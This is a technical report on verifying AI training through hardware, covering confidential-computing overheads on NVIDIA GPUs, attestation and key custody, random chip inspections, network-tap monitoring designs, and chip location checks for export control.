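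Zhu and colleagues concluded that the overhead shrinks as models grow, but a constant delay per token could also explain their results. For the two smaller models on the H100, confidential mode added roughly 0.6 milliseconds per token. The 70-billion-parameter model, which they had compressed to fit on one GPU, needed about 400 milliseconds per token. The same delay would add only about 0.15% to that, so the overhead would have appeared close to zero. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), a later test on one H100, found a fairly stable loss of throughput, but the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

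The slowdown from confidential mode can depend more on software than on the chip. Asad and Grunseid ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 with the standard version of SGLang, a program for serving language models, and confidential mode cut throughput by 34% to 39%. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but confidential mode made the GPU wait for the copy. After they moved the copying to a separate worker, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost 1% or less of its throughput in most tests.

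Inference on several GPUs can also lose little performance in confidential mode. With the improved software, a model of 229 billion parameters spread over eight B200s lost about 3% when generating long answers, but 14% when generating short ones. The GPUs exchange large amounts of data while processing the prompt but only small amounts for each token they generate, so the overall loss is smaller when the answer is long. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its table for a 397-billion-parameter model on the newer B300 shows losses between 1.0% and 7.5%.

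Training is more like reading a prompt than writing an answer. The GPUs process a large batch at once and exchange a lot of data at every step.

### From one GPU to eight

For about the first two years, nobody could measure training on several GPUs with full protection, because NVIDIA's software did not support it. The table shows the largest setup that a single confidential virtual machine could use.

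| Date | Largest supported set-up | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (early access) and February 2024 (general release) | One H100 | None |
| By August 2025 | Eight H100s or H200s in one server, or one B200 | Unencrypted |
| By June 2026 | Eight B200s in one server | Encrypted |

NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in the H100's eight-GPU mode because the GPU's copy engines would otherwise have to encrypt and decrypt all the traffic, which could slow some workloads. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, someone with physical access could therefore compromise the data, but they would need hard-to-find equipment and would probably have to modify the circuit board.

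A verifier might be able to tolerate unencrypted links, because the prover already knows its own weights and gains little by spying on the links. The verifier should worry more about the prover changing data in transit. The encryption NVIDIA uses elsewhere in confidential mode would detect such changes.

The eight-GPU mode for Blackwell arrived later than NVIDIA's white paper suggested. Nertney and Mandakolathur described it in August 2025, but according to release notes that NVIDIA (2025) issued the same month, each confidential virtual machine could use only one B200. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who could not get NVLink working was told to wait for a later release. A user eventually reported success with eight B200s and driver version 590.

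### Two very different results for training

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) lacked the software for an encrypted multi-GPU mode, so they emulated one in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. Before updating the weights, the GPUs must combine their gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change.

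The GPUs usually do this with a ring all-reduce. Each one splits its gradients into pieces and passes them around a ring, adding its own contribution to each piece that arrives. The completed sums then go around the ring so that every GPU has them all. With n GPUs, this takes 2(n − 1) rounds. In each round a GPU encrypts one outgoing piece and decrypts one incoming piece. If a training step contains k all-reduces, each GPU therefore performs

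4 × k × (n − 1)

cryptographic operations per step. Training GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, took 142 all-reduces per step. On four GPUs, that means 1,704 operations, and on eight it means 3,976.

Without encryption, these exchanges took at most 2.6% of the running time for GPT-2-XL, because the GPUs did them while computing. With encryption, a training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average across six image and language models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. On eight GPUs, a step took about 16 times as long on average and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

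Lee and colleagues recovered much of this by sending fewer, larger messages. With that change, training GPT-2-XL took 1.62 times as long as normal on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. They also tried fully sharded training on two GPUs, in which each GPU permanently stores only part of the model, and it took just 21% longer.

These figures are a poor guide to NVIDIA's current hardware. Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' general-purpose processors, whereas Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits for NVLink. For language models, running times under their emulation differed from those on a real H100 in confidential mode by only 1.3% on average. However, that comparison used one GPU, so it could not test the traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown. GPT-2-XL was also an extreme case because each GPU had room for only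 one training example per step, so each step did little arithmetic relative to the time spent on encryption.

Asad and Grunseid measured actual training runs of two models on their eight B200s. One was a dense model with 41 billion parameters, which uses all its weights for every token, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They ran the dense model with 16-bit numbers and again with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but should allow faster arithmetic.

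| Model | Time per step, mode off | Time per step, mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid summarize the training overhead of confidential mode as 10% to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit result. They attribute that result to 8-bit arithmetic shortening each step, so that communication takes up a larger share of it. But the 8-bit steps took longer than the 16-bit ones even with confidential mode off, so the explanation doesn't fit their data.

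They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but the lower NVLink speed alone can't account for all of it. The 8-bit run slowed by 24%, whereas at the all-reduce speeds they measured on four GPUs, even a step consisting only of all-reduces would take 19% longer (185 ÷ 156 = 1.19). The longer delay on small messages and the loss of multicast, which confidential mode blocks, may also have contributed. Multicast lets the switches between GPUs send one message to several of them.

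Even so, 13% is the best available figure for the overhead in ordinary training on one server. It is far below the emulation results but well above what NVIDIA's promise of "nearly identical throughput" in Blackwell's confidential mode implies.

### The cost of a large run

Suppose that a training run needs 1.5 million H100-days, which is 10,000 chips for 150 days. No published benchmark gives the slowdown for training on eight H100s in confidential mode, so this example borrows the 13% measured on B200s:

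- extra computing: 1.5 million × 0.13 = 195,000 chip-days
- extra time on 10,000 chips: 195,000 ÷ 10,000 = 19.5 days

At the 1% overhead that Shavit considered more acceptable, the run would need 15,000 extra chip-days and finish a day and a half late. At 20%, it would need 300,000 extra chip-days and finish a month late. The measured overhead is closer to the level that Shavit thought developers would resist. An H100 run might have less overhead than the example suggests, because the H100's eight-GPU mode does not encrypt NVLink traffic.

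Shavit's weight snapshots would add to this if the CPU took them through the encrypted link. Copying the full memory of an H100 takes about 20 seconds at NVIDIA's stated speed, and a B200 would need nearly as long at 10 gigabytes per second. With one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 10,000 chips would need 1,000 snapshots a day. If each snapshot paused the whole run for 20 seconds, the run would lose over five and a half hours a day, or 23% of its time. To avoid this, designers would have to copy only the weights, take many snapshots at once, or find a way to copy them in the background.

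### Beyond one server

None of these benchmarks covers more than eight GPUs, so none includes traffic between servers. A feature called GPUDirect RDMA normally lets a server's network card read a GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode, and an operations guide from late that year (NVIDIA, 2025) still lists it as unsupported. Asad and Grunseid found it blocked on their B200s in 2026. Without it, data sent to another server must go through both servers' CPUs, using the slow encrypted link at each end.

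For the 41-billion-parameter model, exchanging gradients across many servers would add roughly 4 seconds to a training step that took 15.8 seconds on one server. With the model's weights divided among eight GPUs and each gradient stored in two bytes, each GPU holds about 10 gigabytes of gradients. In a ring all-reduce, it would send about 20 gigabytes and receive the same amount, at a combined rate of 10 gigabytes per second. Engineers could reduce the delay by overlapping some of the exchange with computation or by exchanging gradients less often, but nobody has published a measurement of how much this would help.

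Hardware under development may ease the problem. Asad and Grunseid expect the detour through the CPU to become unnecessary if the CPU, the GPU and the network card all support direct encrypted access. NVIDIA also announced in January that its next system would extend confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, with sales due to begin in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). A training run on 10,000 GPUs would still need about 139 of these racks.

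Some costs would appear only in a long run on thousands of chips. Because the chips work in step, an occasional delay on one can hold up the rest, and a short test on eight GPUs would rarely show this. When a chip fails, engineers restart the run from saved weights. In confidential mode, a GPU must be reset and wiped before it can open a new encrypted session, and then it must attest again. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long start-up or attestation takes. Full confidential mode also disables the performance counters that engineers use to find out why a GPU is slow. To use them, engineers would have to switch to devtools mode, in which a GPU fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

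## Security against an owner who holds the chip

A prover could accept these delays, keep confidential mode on for a whole training run, and still cheat, because it owns the machines. It can open a server and spend months tampering with the hardware unobserved. An attestation report is good evidence only if the prover can't extract the chip's keys or interfere with what the chip measures. Chipmakers designed today's protections for the cloud business, where an owner has much less reason to attack its own chips.

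### What the chipmakers leave out

Confidential computing protects a tenant from the machine's operator. In a check on AI training, the prover is usually both tenant and operator, so nobody on the site has an interest in keeping the protection intact. The verifier depends on that protection but has no data on the machine and may be in another country.

The likely attackers also differ. A cloud company worries about a rogue employee, whom security cameras and locked cages will usually deter. A state that is breaking a treaty controls the cameras and cages itself. Gloria Z adds that such a state may have had access to the data center before monitoring began and may have influence over the chipmakers.

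NVIDIA intends its confidential mode to withstand software attacks and "basic physical attacks," but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, such as cutting a GPU's power. This scope is the same in Nertney's 2023 white paper and the 2025 edition by Nertney and Mandakolathur. The mode also relies on the TEE of an AMD or Intel CPU. NVIDIA aims to protect the server's main memory against basic physical attacks, but that protection has to come from the CPU maker, and both AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks of this kind from what their TEEs are meant to withstand.

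In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the guarantees of current TEEs. AMD said on October 28, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks "are out of scope" for SEV-SNP. Intel said the same day, in *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research did not change its position that such attacks were out of scope. However, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released fixes in December 2025 for another problem that requires physical access, even though it maintained that the problem fell outside the threat model.

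These responses make sense for products sold to cloud companies. Gloria Z observes that a company gains little commercially by making its product withstand the most extreme adversaries. CNAS had anticipated this and proposed that the US Department of Commerce promise chipmakers future access to export markets if they built in a specified set of security features. The department would choose those features by studying the likely attackers in each market.

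### Three kinds of owner

How much the exclusions matter depends on which of CNAS's three settings applies. In the minimally adversarial setting, the chip's owner is a company that has little to gain from cheating and would never open its own servers. The main dangers are careless staff and software attacks, which commercial confidential mode was built to resist. A domestic regulator may often be dealing with companies like this, since it can also demand records and impose civil or criminal penalties.

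A covertly adversarial owner will tamper with hardware if it expects to get away with it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies a rule from cryptography to this case. Cheating does not pay if

(chance of detection) × (cost of being caught) > (expected gain)

If a state would lose ten times as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 10% should in theory deter it. A verifier therefore needs several ways to notice an attack rather than perfect hardware, because a prover who wants to stay hidden must evade all of them every time.

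Cankaya also describes two problems with this reasoning. A prover can build a copy of the monitoring system and practice in secret until an attack works reliably. When a check fails, the verifier may also be unable to tell cheating from a random hardware error. Detection becomes much less useful if the prover can plausibly blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya suggests testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on steps for investigating any other anomalies.

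Once an owner dismisses the inspectors and switches off the reporting, the verifier knows that the agreement has failed, so the security of attestation hardly matters. This setting is harder for export controls and operating licenses than for verification, because they rely on the chip itself to block unauthorized use. The chip would have to resist attacks by a well-equipped laboratory indefinitely, and no vendor of a current TEE promises that.

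### Who holds the keys

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), written with blockchain applications in mind, points out that current TEEs are secure only if the manufacturer is honest and the people on site, such as the chip's owner, don't attack the hardware. Even if the manufacturer is honest, the physical chip could still be weak.

Attestation on an NVIDIA GPU depends on several keys, and each would allow a different kind of fraud:

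- Anyone with NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could approve a version that reports normally but skips the logging.
- Anyone who had kept a copy of a chip's identity key could imitate that chip.
- Anyone able to issue certificates under NVIDIA's root key could invent a chip and sign reports of any measurements, with no hardware at all.

A cloud customer can accept these risks because NVIDIA would ruin its business by abusing the keys, but a foreign government has to consider what NVIDIA's own government might force the company to do. NVIDIA says it destroys all other copies of the identity keys, but the foreign government can't verify this because no inspection can rule out a remaining copy somewhere.

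The main security worry depends on which country is verifying the other. If China were verifying American data centers that use NVIDIA chips, the vendor would be under the prover's jurisdiction, so China would worry about forged reports. If the United States were verifying Chinese data centers with the same chips, the Chinese prover would worry that the firmware was leaking the prover's secrets. Giving the verifier the signing key, an option Baker and colleagues raised, would reduce the worry about forgery but increase the worry about leaks. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty, and calls the vendor's control of keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept.

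One partial remedy is to require keys from several parties for an attestation, so that no single company could forge one. Another is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a chip's identity from tiny accidental variations in its manufacture, so that the vendor never has to choose a key and burn it in. Someone would still have to record which identities belong to genuine chips.

### What open designs settle

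The open roots of trust that Shavit favored, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, address only part of this distrust. Shavit wanted verifiers to be confident above all that nobody can change the identity burned into a chip, that the chip starts only signed firmware, and that an attacker can't steal its keys. A published design largely addresses the first two concerns, but the third also depends on how the finished chip behaves physically.

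Gloria Z, who used to be pessimistic about open root-of-trust designs, notes that some are now in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But they leave large gaps. A root of trust is a small part of a GPU, and publishing its design does not open the rest of the firmware or determine who holds the signing keys.

It also does not prove that the factory built the chip as designed. According to Cankaya, researchers have demonstrated changes made during manufacturing that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes one review of that work as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

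Gloria Z and Cankaya draw opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Gloria Z thinks the many security problems can be fixed, and expects hardware to become easier to audit, as encryption software and operating systems did once rivals came to depend on the same code. Cankaya urges researchers to stop prioritizing AI chips that two rival states would both trust. The history of arms control supports Cankaya's view for a treaty needed soon, since an AI chip is far more complex than anything arms control researchers have managed to certify. Gloria Z's case is stronger over a longer period, or between parties who distrust each other less.

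### How many chips to inspect

Shavit proposes random physical inspection as a safeguard against a determined state, arguing that most attacks on hardware damage a chip in ways that would be almost impossible to hide from a later inspection. The START treaties offer a precedent. Under them, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for the same right.

An inspector can visit the data center, or the prover can remove a server's storage and send the chips to a neutral site. The второй option may suit a prover who doesn't want foreign inspectors in the building. The inspector confirms that the serial number matches the chip requested, which also shows that the prover hasn't secretly resold it. The inspector then checks the hashes in the chip's log and, after that, looks for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism.

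The verifier needs to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect uses these symbols:

- H is the size of the run in operations
- a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the prover owns
- f is the average number of weight snapshots a chip takes per day
- Tₘ is the length of one inspection period in days
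- p is the desired probability of catching the run
- s is the number of chips to inspect in each period

The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a chip picked at random took part with probability H/(aTC). The probability that it took at least one snapshot during an inspection period is 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). Multiplying the two gives x, the chance that one inspection finds evidence:

x = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

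All of n inspections fail with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p gives the total number of inspections needed during the run, and dividing by the number of periods, T/Tₘ, gives the number per period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x)] × (Tₘ / T)

Take Shavit's example of a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations by a prover with 100,000 H100s. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, inspections follow a 30-day cycle, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of success. If the run lasts a year:

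- computing needed: 1.27 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.47 million chip-days
- chips needed: 1.47 million ÷ 365 ≈ 4,030, or 4.03% of the total
- chance per inspection: 0.0403 × 0.950 ≈ 0.0383
- inspections needed: ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0383) ≈ 59

Shavit's table gives 60 inspections a year, or about five a month. If the prover shortens the same run to 30 days, it needs about 49,000 chips, almost half its stock. Each inspection then has a 47% chance of success, and the formula gives only 3.7 inspections a month, or about 45 a year.

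A prover that spreads its training run over a longer time is therefore harder to catch. Shavit estimates that this raises its chance of escape by less than 5%, but the effect is larger here because the fast run would use so many of the chips. A verifier who inspected 45 chips a year would miss the year-long run about 17% of the time, instead of 10%. It is safer to plan for the longest run that the prover might attempt.

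The number of inspections rises steeply for smaller runs and larger stocks of chips. Shavit's figures for a year, with the other assumptions unchanged, are:

| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for one year | Inspections, 100,000 chips owned | Inspections, 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
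| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The figures apply only to catching a run that reaches 2H operations, where H is the legal limit. Snapshots from the first H operations can't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped there. To catch runs at the limit itself, a verifier has to use H/2 in the formula, which roughly doubles the inspections.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to detect training runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector each year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

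The weakest assumption is that an inspector always recognizes tampering. If inspectors missed it half the time at random, the verifier in the worked example would need about 119 inspections instead of 59, which is still manageable. But if the prover has a technique that leaves no trace the inspectors know how to find, no number of inspections will detect it. A state could develop such a technique on its own chips before risking it on monitored ones.

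### Seals and overlapping checks

Tamper-evident packaging helps inspectors because any attempt to reach the chip leaves a mark. CNAS suggested that outside laboratories could develop enclosures for chipmakers to adopt. The enclosure may have to cover more than the chip, because someone could tamper with other parts of the server without marking the chip.

Cankaya doubts that seals can replace guards. Seals, cameras and unclonable functions all help, but a verifier who doesn't know a state's full capabilities can't be sure that the seals would reveal every intrusion. Cankaya doesn't expect that to change soon, if ever. There is also no suitable product to buy for whole data centers. Existing standards for shielded rooms and filters aim to stop an openly hostile spy from extracting any information, and some of that equipment sells in small numbers and needs mostly manual assembly and testing.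 A treaty would need less protective equipment that factories could make quickly and in large numbers.

Another response is to use several imperfect checks together. Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If three checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violation would escape all three one time in eight.

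The benefit of combining checks disappears if their failures have a common cause. Chip features and an attached device that both depend on keys from the same vendor would fail together if the vendor cooperated with the prover. A whistleblower doesn't depend on those keys, so adding human sources helps more than adding a third electronic check that does. Combining checks also helps only if they cover the same violation.

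### Doing without a trusted chip

Cankaya's own design takes distrust of chips as its starting point. It treats the prover's AI chips as unreliable witnesses and watches the cables instead. The hash-recording device by Cankaya and colleagues could serve as one component. The full system works like this:

1. Optical splitters copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. A simple device called a network tap hashes the copy without interpreting it. The tap runs no software that an attacker could change.
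2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier over a fiber that is also split, so the prover receives the same signal. The prover recalculates the hashes to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the original traffic and a list of what it says each part contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must bring the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data center.
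5. At least three separate systems there re-run the computation. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. A result leaves the room only if all of them agree.

If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, or the three systems disagree, the parties investigate.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but each still needs trusted hardware of its own. Repeating AI work takes powerful accelerators, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Cankaya therefore pairs each accelerator with a much simpler computer that sends it the inputs but not the output that the prover declared. Without that output, a compromised accelerator can't fake a match and has to do the computation correctly. The only parts that both sides must inspect and accept are simple optical and physical ones,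 such as splitters made of two fused strands of glass, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

Sampling works much as in Shavit's scheme, but the verifier checks records of work instead of chips. If 3,000 random checks all succeed, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. But 100,000 H100s at full speed could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, and 0.1% of that is more than three times the 10²⁴-operation threshold in the institute's draft treaty. If each record covers the same amount of computing, the verifier would need roughly 7,300 checks for a 90% chance of catching a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations. Software can run that many checks far more easily than inspectors can visit 7,300 chips.

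Several parts of the system do not exist yet, and training is harder to monitor than inference. For inference, the monitored group can be as small as a few hundred accelerators, with modest traffic across its boundary. A training run may need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links inside it, which would probably sample the light at random. The re-run must also reproduce the original output exactly, so the prover has to record the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the number of examples processed together.

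The prover might also try to send data past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes using jamming and filters to keep these leaks below a few kilobits per second, reasoning that little useful AI work could get through at that rate. The evaluation room needs much stricter protection, because a leak of even a few bits there could matter to the prover.

All of this depends on control of the building. The verifier needs sensors around the site, a record of who enters and what they touch, and regular inspection of the cables and splitters. The prover must allow foreign equipment next to its most valuable secrets. Cankaya's design avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust, but a state could not use it to prove anything without admitting inspectors.

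## Signed firmware and attestation in commercial use

Companies already use signed software and attestation to control or check machines, including ones they don't own. The early proposals cited several of these systems as precedents. How well each precedent applies to AI training depends on whom the system serves and whom it restrains.

| System | What it enforces | On whose behalf | Against whom |
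|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's iPhone | The phone runs only approved software | Apple, and owners who fear theft | Thieves, malware authors, and owners who want other software |
| Google's data-center checks | Machines must show that nobody has compromised their chips | Google | Anyone who tampers with Google's machines |
| TPM checks in multiplayer games | A player's computer must pass a check against cheating | The game company and honest players | The computer's owner |
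| Intel On Demand | Some processor functions stay locked until the customer buys a license | Intel | Customers who have not paid |
| NVIDIA's 2021 mining limit | A graphics card mines one cryptocurrency at about half speed | NVIDIA, and gamers who want cards | Buyers who mine |

### Phones, data centers and games

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) attributes the iPhone's restrictions to the Secure Enclave, a security module also found in MacBooks. The module lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run, which deters theft and helps block unauthorized apps. Apple's system shows that a company can enforce signature checks on a mass-market device even when some owners object.

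Apple's app approval is a weaker precedent for Shavit's stricter option, in which a server trusted by the verifier signs every training program. An app is a finished product meant for public release, whereas a laboratory's training code is secret and changes often, and each change would need a new review. Approving a program also wouldn't determine what data it trains on, just as Apple's approval of a web browser doesn't cover the pages people read with it.

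Google owns the machines it checks, so its checks offer little evidence about whether this approach would work against a hostile owner. They are a better precedent for a company protecting its own cluster from intruders.

The anti-cheating checks do have to work against a hostile computer owner. They work partly because the game company can deny players access to its servers if their computers fail the check. A verifier of AI training can't withhold access in this way, because the prover already has the chips, the code and the data. The verifier would have to rely on legal penalties or on control over the supply of future chips. A game company can also still ban a cheat that it catches late, whereas a prover keeps its forbidden model even after the verifier discovers the training run.

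Intel On Demand, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites as a licensing system in commercial use, is closer to the operating license that CNAS proposed. Intel's licenses unlock particular functions, however, whereas an operating license would have to be able to stop the whole chip. In one version that CNAS describes, the chip would use up its license as it performed operations, then slow down or switch off, so it would need a meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists quantities a chip could count, including running time, energy, arithmetic operations and bytes moved to memory, and suggests that counting more than one would make tampering harder. A reliable meter would help with completeness, since it would count undeclared as well as declared work. But the same paper described research on licensing for AI hardware as being at an early stage in 2025.

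### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA's mining limit is the closest precedent for monitoring AI chips because, unlike these systems, it had to detect what kind of computation a GPU was doing.

In early 2021, gamers struggled to find graphics cards because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid card owners for computing huge numbers of hashes. On February 18, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by around 50%. NVIDIA also launched a separate line of processors for miners, so it had a commercial reason to keep the gaming and mining markets apart.

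The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, 2021. Within three weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that lacked part of the card's limit on cryptocurrency mining. The cards accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it, so no attacker had to steal a key or break the signature check. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) pointed out that people could go on sharing copies and that the driver had no expiry date. A monitoring scheme that relies on signed firmware would face the same risk, because one careless release could give every prover a validly signed version without the logging.

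NVIDIA extended the limit that May. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling announced that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have it and would carry a label on the box. The limit did not apply to cards that people had already bought. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, the new cards' firmware required a minimum driver version, which ruled out drivers written before the limit. This form of anti-rollback depended on changing the cards before sale, which is not possible for a retrofit of AI chips that have already been sold.

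Miners eventually got around most or all of the limit. Ethereum stopped using this kind of mining on September 15, 2022, and NVIDIA removed the limit about a month later, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). When the magazine tested a card on Ethereum Classic, a currency with a nearly identical algorithm, the new driver raised the card's speed from 75 million to just over 103 million hashes per second. The old driver had still been slowing the card by about 27%, so the mechanism could restrain an owner who made no effort to evade it.

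Training would be harder to recognize than Ethereum mining. Ethereum miners all had to compute the same public function, or the network would reject their results, so NVIDIA's engineers had one known function to detect. Even so, the limit slowed some similar currencies and left others at full speed. A training program has no required form, so its developer can rearrange the arithmetic in many ways. Much of that arithmetic also appears in other work, such as running a finished model.

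The rewards for evasion differ too. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day. If that was enough to motivate people to defeat the limit, a government that wants a forbidden model will try much harder. Shavit's scheme avoids part of the problem because its firmware records weights for later inspection and doesn't have to recognize a violation on the spot. The scheme must still distinguish training from exempt work.

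### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A simpler question in enforcing export controls is whether a chip is still where its buyer promised to keep it. CNAS describes a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips, set them up in a data center in Malaysia so that inspectors would find them there, and then sent them to China. One inspection could not prevent this, but a check every few days could reveal that the chips were gone.

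Location verification is a repeated check of this kind. It combines a signed reply with a time limit:

1. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns it.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from the expected chip.
4. The verifier calculates the greatest distance that the signal could have covered in that time.

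If the round trip takes time t, the distance d between the server and the chip satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The 2 is there because the signal travels both ways. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometers away. The nearest point of Hainan, China's large southern island, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland. A reply after 14 milliseconds would give a limit of 2,100 kilometers and leave the question open.

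The true distance will usually be much shorter than the limit, because light travels through optical fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to sign.

*The Chip Security Act*, in which the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund defends a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, puts the precision of these checks at about 50 miles (80 kilometers). To guarantee that precision by timing the chip's reply, a server would have to receive it within about 0.53 milliseconds, so the server would have to be close to the data center and the chip would have to sign very quickly. Ruling out a whole country is often much easier. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that a company like NVIDIA would need a firmware update costing under $1 million and 100 to 500 landmark servers costing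 $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

CSIS also reports critics' worry that owners could fool the check with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. These tricks could mislead a system that looks up internet addresses or treats delay as an estimate of distance. They don't defeat a check that uses delay only to set a maximum distance, because they add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away. To make the chip seem closer, a smuggler would need a machine near the server that can sign with the chip's key, so the check's security depends on how well the chip protects that key.

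Other objections are harder to answer. Some data centers have no outside connection, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply doesn't prove that someone has moved a chip. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the bill allows on-site audits at disconnected sites instead. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

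That last weakness also makes the check feasible. The chip only has to keep a key secret and sign a short message promptly. Nobody has to find the weights in its memory, interpret a program, judge a dataset or re-run any training, and the prover reveals almost nothing about its work. Regular replies would still help a treaty verifier confirm that declared chips remain in declared buildings, but they would not help it find undeclared chips or learn what the declared ones had computed.

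### From prototypes to NVIDIA's fleet software

The CAIS Action Fund says that working prototypes of location verification already exist on H100s. This is plausible, since each H100 has its own key and can sign a nonce. But a prototype doesn't show how often the check would fail across thousands of data centers. Trade associations have asked for validation on a global scale before any mandate, and the CAIS Action Fund replies that the associations oppose the deployment that would supply this evidence.

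NVIDIA confirmed in December 2025 that it had built its own location software. According to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report published in The Star, the software uses the GPU's confidential-computing features and measures the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. NVIDIA's announcement that month presented the software mainly as a way to monitor power use, temperature and faults. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it could read data from the GPUs but not change their settings.

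The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 at no charge (Converge Digest, 2026). A program on each server collects signed measurements from the GPU, daily or on demand, and sends them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which checks them. NVIDIA has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects. Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor an H100's health but can't attest to its firmware, even though the H100 made the early proposals seem practical. In its account of the release, NVIDIA describes customers grouping their machines by physical or cloud location but doesn't mention measuring network delay.

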